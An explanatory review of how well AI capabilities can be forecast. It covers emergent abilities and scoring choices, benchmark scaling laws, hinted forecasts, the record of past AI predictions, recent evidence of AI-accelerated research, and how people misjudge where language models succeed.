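A model whose accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80 has learned a great deal, but its score on whole ten-token answers rises only from 0.1% to 11%. On a 100-question test, the weaker model would probably score zero and seem to have no ability. A smaller improvement per token, from 0.80 to 0.99, then raises the score from 11% to 90%.

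Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the models improved steadily with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also could not test any version of GPT-3 between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a steep but smooth improvement across that range would look like a sudden jump.

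Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect even though the answer is a single letter. With two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 49% gets no credit, while one that gives it 51% gets full credit. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities. They also found that over 92% of the jumps Wei had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under two all-or-nothing scores.

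### Why smoother scores don't settle the matter

Users usually need the whole answer to be right. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, so the score that jumps matters to anyone who wants to know when a model will be useful. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding still helps, because a forecaster can predict the accuracy per token and calculate the whole-answer score from it. But small errors in the per-token forecast become larger errors in the whole-answer score. For ten-token answers, a forecaster who predicts 0.95 per token when the truth is 0.90 will expect 60% of answers to be right, when only 35% will be.

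Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that were trained on addition from different random starting points and tested on longer sums. Even on a continuous measure, the results fell into two separate clusters. Two developers using the same training method could therefore get models of different ability, and a forecast of the average would match neither model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such work, concludes that well-chosen scores remove only some of the irregularity.

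A sharp jump in ability can still be predictable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a network can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as proof that emergence is not a mirage. The jump is real, though Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that real jumps were impossible. But anyone who has worked out the minimum knows exactly which networks will fail. For planning, whether developers can predict a jump matters much more than how steep it is.

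### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Researchers have since tried to forecast scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the others fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trend. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a smooth curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

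Five months later, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results. The researchers trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted the formula −log Q = A/C^α to each benchmark. Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, C is the computation used in training, and A and α are fitted constants. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

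The two findings are compatible. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if it fitted a straight line after a simple transformation, so they excluded the S-shaped curves that other forecasters try to use. Krajewski and colleagues used one consistent recipe and left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their method works well once a family of models has begun to show an ability, but it can't predict when the ability will first appear.

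*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found forecasts useful only if the largest model used to make them was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. OpenAI's method for forecasting GPT-4's programming ability required problems that several smaller models could sometimes solve. Before training ended, the company registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and it reported that they were very accurate for one group of fairly easy problems, but it had left out the 15 hardest problems in the set.

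The same report describes a trend that reversed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models did worse on this test as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did well.

Other researchers look for patterns across many existing models instead of training their own. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences in their scores. Several supposedly emergent skills followed smooth S-shaped curves when plotted against these abilities, and data from smaller models was enough to reveal the curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecasts. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2 points, 44%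 lower than that of a standard S-shaped formula. This is partly because it uses more information about a model's predictions than their average loss.

Average loss can mislead as a guide to a model's abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially in how well they perform tasks. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the pre-training data stay the same.

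### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

Prediction is hardest when every affordable model scores near zero, which is the case that made emergence worrying. Many different curves fit a row of near-zero scores, so the scores don't show which curve is right. For example, an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted that a much larger one would solve almost 100% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 12%.

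One way to predict when an ability will appear is to give small models extra training on the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that this makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that the amount of extra training determines how much weaker. By measuring this relationship, researchers can estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability without extra training.

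A newer method gives the models hints. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show a model part of a worked solution, hide some of the words in the solution, or let a stronger model that has seen it influence each token. Even weak models then solve some of the problems. Leaving aside a floor and a ceiling, their formula is:

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here σ is again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and the βs are constants. Because the C and H terms are added together, more help can make up for a smaller model. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, showing half the solution (H = 0.5) adds 3 to the sum, as much as raising C by 1.5, or using about 30 times as much computation. Researchers estimate the constants from small models with hints, then set H to 0 to predict how a large model will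 do without hints.

On the Qwen2.5 example, the hinted forecast was wrong by 3 points instead of 88. Over several families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The table sets the errors for the largest Delphi model, with and without hints, beside those of Krajewski and colleagues:

| What researchers forecast | Computation of the target compared with the largest model used in the forecast | Error |
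|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average |
| GSM8K (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 5.6 points |
| GSM8K for the largest Delphi model, ordinary curve | 1,000 times | 13 points |
| GSM8K for the largest Delphi model, with hints | 1,000 times | Less than 3 points |

The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the problems, so the ordinary curve predicted only half of its score. The hinted result is impressive, but van Adrichem and colleagues tested it on models that already existed, and a forecast made in advance would be a harder test. The hinted result also depended on training several small models of each size. With a single training run at most sizes, the average error for Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, which fits the finding that chance affects which models acquire an ability.

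Developers may also get a warning during training by looking inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small networks with identical settings and recorded when each learned to continue a pattern it had seen earlier in the text. A simpler component, which attends to the previous token, has to form first. The networks developed this component in almost exactly the same order as they later gained the ability, and it typically formed about 15% of the training period before the ability appeared.

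This worked because researchers already knew what the ability was built from. When Howe used an artificial language in which the component was useful for another reason, the component formed in all ten networks that could not develop the ability, giving a false alarm each time. A more complete signal avoided these false alarms. For most abilities that people worry about, such as breaking into computer systems, nobody has identified comparable components.

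### Reasoning training and agents

All these curves use pre-training computation or loss as their measure of size, but a growing share of a model's ability comes from later stages. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change scores substantially without any change in the amount of pre-training. From late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which curves fitted to earlier models did not account for.

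Reasoning models had a surprisingly modest effect on broad averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability. A forecast made on that scale in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed, and every model that then set a new record was a reasoning model. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) suggests that the overall trend combines separate contributions from base models and reasoning, and that it will continue only if there are further breakthroughs. Kurzweil says much the same about computer hardware. A steady overall trend may therefore depend on inventions that nobody can forecast individually.

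Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes them with an S-shaped formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The formula fits well on problems like those in the training data, once training is well under way. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a simpler formula in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Forecasts were highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the computation already used, but less so for coding and planning. A factor of two is much smaller than the factor of 300 over which Marin successfully forecast loss.

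The arithmetic of the ten-token answer also applies to agents, whose tasks can take many more steps. If a task has 100 steps and every one must succeed, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish the task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish 90% of the time. A small improvement per step could therefore look like a sudden new ability to do a day's work. This calculation is only a rough guide because real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so forecasters must also predict how well they recover.

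Ruan found that simpler benchmarks could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent quite precisely. But long tasks are expensive to test. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, one attempt at a simulated cyberattack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model. Testers who can afford only a few attempts can't tell an ability that works 1% of the time from one that doesn't exist. Hints might help here too, such as starting an agent from the middle of a successful attempt, but van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried this.

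### What developers can know before training

A developer who scales up a familiar training recipe can forecast the new model's loss very accurately, and its average score over many benchmarks fairly well. Forecasts for a single benchmark can realistically come within a few points if smaller models already show some of the ability. If they show none, the hinted forecasts suggest that prediction is becoming possible, though it did not seem possible in 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published nine months before those forecasts, said researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emergent abilities easier to forecast.

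All of these methods need an existing test, and giving models hints also requires worked solutions. Ganguli and colleagues argued that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until someone happens to give it the right input. When a company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game called AI Dungeon, players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. Forecasters can estimate when models will solve a given set of chemistry problems, but they have no past scores to extrapolate from for an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

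An ability can also appear in a model that has not changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Wei and colleagues had found that such prompting helped with mathematics problems only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more, so the gain depended on both the size of the model and a discovery about how to use it. A scaling law can account for model size, but predicting the year in which a particular ability will arrive also requires guessing how fast developers will add computation and what techniques they will discover, and those guesses rest on human judgement alone.

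## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Since the 1950s, researchers have been predicting how fast AI will advance, and many of the dates they gave have passed. In the past decade, large groups have also answered the same questions at the same time, making it possible to compare types of forecasters as well as individuals like Kurzweil.

### Early predictions

The oldest forecasts gave dates for human-level AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises an earlier analysis of such dates. They were "all over the map", did not converge over time, and looked no different whether they came from experts or non-experts. It was also hard to tell whose predictions to trust. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, seemed best qualified to predict its progress, but they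 were badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom many AI researchers dismissed, foresaw the difficulties much better.

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of the original AI forecasts and found that they were too optimistic mainly from 1956 to 1973, although people often conclude that such forecasts always are. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start designing ever better machines in about 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

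In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. This is the best-known example of an overoptimistic AI forecast, but the quotation may be false, as Minsky vehemently denied having said it. After about 1973 few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders.

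Even at the height of the optimism, many researchers were cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The largest group was right, since no such system existed in 2022.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. Alexander graded their median answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers had predicted the right year for the essay. Six milestones had come sooner than they expected and six later, and only one of these misses fell outside their 90% range.

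However, respondents' views on the biggest question were not very firm. Grace asked it in two ways that mean almost the same thing. The median answer was 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived sooner than the median forecast. None arrived later, but none could have, because the earliest date the researchers had given was 2024. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges, and some had happened before the survey. The researchers expected AI to beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2027, but a system called Pluribus had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that they had put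 between four and ten years away. The tasks they expected AI to master first were also hardly correlated with the ones it did master.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date moved back by three years between them. Someone who always says "in seven years" would have been right about the history essay in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. If Alexander is right, the first survey's good results were partly luck.

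### Superforecasters

AI researchers may lack practice at forecasting, which is a different skill from building AI. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. The outcomes of 38 of the short-term questions they answered are now known.

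The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The Brier penalties for those forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the maximum of 1.

One plausible reason is that superforecasters learn to start from how often something has happened before. That works well for elections and wars, but AI systems have never done most of the things these questions cover. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that gives more weight to users with good records, have a milder version of the problem. They beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by an average of 1.25 points on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Alexander notes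 that the AI questions may just have been harder.

AI systems now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems. Their average lead was 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. But the contest tested forecasting in general, so it doesn't show that AI systems would have predicted AI progress better than people did.

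### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would be by December. They weren't typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

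| Question | Latest value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, later updated to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
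| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The two updated figures come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose results became known while the survey was open. These figures made the FrontierMath forecast easier than it looks, because the remaining rise was from 24% to 40% rather than from 2% to 40%.

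Some respondents explained their reasoning, which helps show why their forecasts were wrong. On Cybench, some cited the difficulty of the tasks without extrapolating from the existing trend. Others thought AI would improve but expected companies not to report it, because a high score would suggest that their models were dangerous.

Many respondents underestimated revenue because they extended the past trend and assumed it would double or triple in a year. It grew almost fivefold. The survey had also given them an out-of-date starting point, but their forecasts would have been too low even from the correct one of about $6.4 billion, since tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

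Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

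The survey shows how accurate a group's median forecast can be, but individuals are often far too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows how overconfidence can be detected before the answers are known. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. If everyone had been well calibrated, about nine in ten would have contained the result. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AI to take everybody's job and among those who thought it a fad.

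### Eighteen months of surprises

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous 18 months, including his own predictions. In March 2025 he had written that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. That August, on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

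In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He thinks a reader who heard those leaders say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen would have done quite well. Their good record over 18 months counts against dismissing their forecasts because they have something to sell, though they still have a motive to exaggerate.

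Most people on the panel expected AI to be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess for when AI would solve a great open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that a model might solve hard problems with known answers well before it could have new ideas.

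Scoring forecasts for December 2026 in October is biased towards finding underestimates, because a forecast that was too low is proven wrong as soon as AI passes it, while one that was too high can't be proven wrong until December. Todd's prediction that the leading AI companies would be earning at a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. But this bias can't explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and a score of 94%. Todd also reports predictions that came true, including that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or the economy as a whole.

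He gives two reasons for his mistakes. First, he misjudged how scores rise. Low scores tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed number of points, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%. Second, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he based his forecast on a rate halfway between the old and the new.

Forecasts that extend a past trend depend on how many years of data they use. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete had historically doubled every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, doubling every 210 days multiplies the length by 11, and doubling every 135 days multiplies it by 42. Two people who both extend the trend can therefore disagree by a factor of almost four.

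### When a trend stops being a guide

The rate may have changed again since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

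The range matters because a milestone six years away at the old rate would be 4.6 years away at 1.3 times that rate, three years away at twice the rate and two years away at three times the rate. These figures hold only if the rate stops rising, which it may not do if better AI keeps speeding up the research.

Professional forecasters did not expect AI progress to accelerate as much as it did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), thezvi's blog post about the report, says that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. It adds that someone looking only at publicly released models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of models that Anthropic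 had not released, so outsiders were extrapolating from incomplete data.

To judge how far to trust a trend whose causes nobody fully understands, Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law passes this test, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it while industrial civilisation survived. The old rate of AI progress does less well. It came from a period when people did nearly all the research, so there was good reason to doubt it once AI could do a share of the work, even before anyone had measured a change.

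The evidence for the new rate has weaknesses of its own:

- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement.
- According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4.
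- Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends had already stopped being a guide to real work. He says that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI managing much shorter tasks than the charts imply. OpenAI's figures for October support him. Working without help, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while on METR's benchmark AI had been completing three-hour tasks 80% of the time since April.

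This is a strong objection to reading a benchmark score as a description of what AI can do in an office, but a weaker objection to forecasts of rapid progress, because OpenAI's figure had doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research have become harder to measure. A benchmark on which AI scores 94% can show almost no further improvement, so forecasters have to keep moving to new tests with shorter histories.

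### How far current forecasts disagree

The METR estimate strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a description of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author later worked with him, judges that most of it was right as of early 2025, but that some events came years earlier than he had predicted. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then far surpasses people.

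Before the METR report, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the report implied. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by bringing their dates forward. The Forecasting Research Institute had polled its panel in April and May, and published the answers in June:

| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
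|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace a company's AI researchers so well that it would rather have AI alone than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, assuming it happens this century |
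| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, June 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, on the same assumption |

The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat the top experts about twenty years before the institute expects it to beat someone at the 90th percentile. Differences in definition often explain why forecasts disagree, but this one makes the disagreement larger, because beating the top experts is harder. The institute's dates would be even later if they counted people who think AI won't reach the 90th percentile this century.

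The institute's panel answered before AI's apparent solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September and before the METR report, and superforecasters have underestimated progress on nearly every scored short-term AI question. Those are good reasons to think that 2047 is too late, but not to accept 2027. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks no better than people who expected it later. Some forecasters expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think that high scores will take a long time to lead to machines that can do whole jobs, and short-term benchmark results can't show whether they are wrong about that delay.

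The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates repeatedly. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that he now expected its main events around 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. Three months later, the group returned to a 2027 date.

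Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But if a year of data can move a forecast by three years in one direction and then back again, readers should expect it to move again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi also takes the METR report very seriously, but he puts the chance of AI replacing AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. That seems reasonable, given how much depends on one report whose evidence is mostly secret.

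### Whether extrapolation has beaten intuition

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that forecasting models predict AI progress better than expert judgement does, and later evidence mostly supports this. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2022 relied on their sense of how hard each task was, and they were wrong even about tasks AI had already done. Respondents to the 2025 survey had recent benchmark scores, and many extended the trend. Their median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, some of those who guessed too low had ignored the trend.

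The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 forecasters looked one year ahead and the others up to several decades, and the groups differed in how much attention they paid to AI. Extrapolation also failed badly on revenue and on the recent acceleration. In both cases people used the right method but assumed too low a rate, so forecasters who extend a trend should also ask what could speed it up or slow it down, and give a wider range than feels natural.

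These forecasts don't give much help in predicting how AI systems will behave, since a score on FrontierMath only counts correct answers. OpenAI's danger ratings are more relevant, but they too concern what a model could do or help someone to do. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast shows the difference between predicting capability and predicting behaviour. It was broadly right about how capable AI would become, but it predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared by 2025.

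Extrapolation should work less well for conduct than for benchmark scores. Scores rise fairly steadily because every developer is trying to raise them and more computing power helps. Nothing raises honesty as steadily. Developers want honest models, but they also reward models for finishing tasks and pleasing users, and a change in how they do this could make the next model more or less honest than the last.

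## Whether people can tell what an AI system will get right

Nobody can test an AI system on everything, so users predict what it will get right by generalising from the answers they have seen. For example, someone who has watched a chatbot correct a spreadsheet formula may have to decide whether to trust it with a tax question.

### What one answer tells people about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's beliefs about whether it will answer another correctly. They call this relationship the "human generalization function". Such generalisations work fairly well when they are about other people. A person who can answer university physics questions can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, but may know nothing about Japanese literature.

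In an online survey, participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The change showed how much they thought the model's answer to one question indicated about its answer to the other. The researchers did not name any model, so a particular system's reputation could not affect the results. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

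In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. For example, a right answer about a television sitcom is no reason to trust a model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used mostly those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 judgements in all.

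People changed their minds in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which had changed them 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the model's answer was correct was right 60% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Mistakes tended to change beliefs more than successes did. BERT estimated that if a model failed an easy question about colours, people would often change their view of whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but a correct answer to the colour question would make little difference.

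Expecting someone who answers one question correctly to answer a similar one correctly is sensible with a person, but it can fail with a language model. Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out which position one football player held after several swaps, then got an almost identical question about her teammate wrong. It also answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy but could not say whether stabbing a man or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar problem called "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but not recognise examples of it.

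### How a better model can give worse results

Vafa and colleagues show with an example that a more capable model can be less useful. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user correctly trusts the weaker model only with arithmetic but wrongly concludes that the stronger one is good at all mathematics. If the user then gives the stronger model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is right two times in three, while the weaker model, used only for arithmetic, is always right.

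Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a mistake does. For every three questions, one of each kind, the stronger model gives two right answers and one wrong one, while the weaker model gives one right answer and leaves the other two questions to the user. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and a question left to the user is worth 0, the stronger model is worth 2 − c and the weaker one is worth 1, so the stronger model is worse when c is above 1. Giving a model a question is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 99% when c is 99.

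The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched what each model could do. A model scored well if people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong, with the second part weighted by c. When c was 1, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored worst, at 0.466. When c was 99, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

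The example proves that this can happen, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it does. When c is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The figures imply that, on the questions each model gets wrong, people would give GPT-4 an average 62% or 63% chance of answering correctly and Alpaca about 61%, which is almost the same. These beliefs were also BERT's estimates for a sample of 500 pairs, and the score doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes overall. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models.

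### Jagged capability

Researchers call an AI system's capability jagged when the system does well at some tasks and badly at others that seem no harder to people. The idea became well known through a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In the experiment, 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after brief training in writing instructions for it.

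About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands could grow most. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company staff included details that changed the answer and that GPT-4 tended to miss.

| | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training |
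|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the shoe work (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Consultants who chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence of the brand advice (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 considerably improved the consultants' shoe work. On a separate problem, it made them more likely to recommend the wrong brand, even though they solved problems of this kind in their jobs. Graders who did not know the right answer found the advice written with AI more coherent. This was true even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand.

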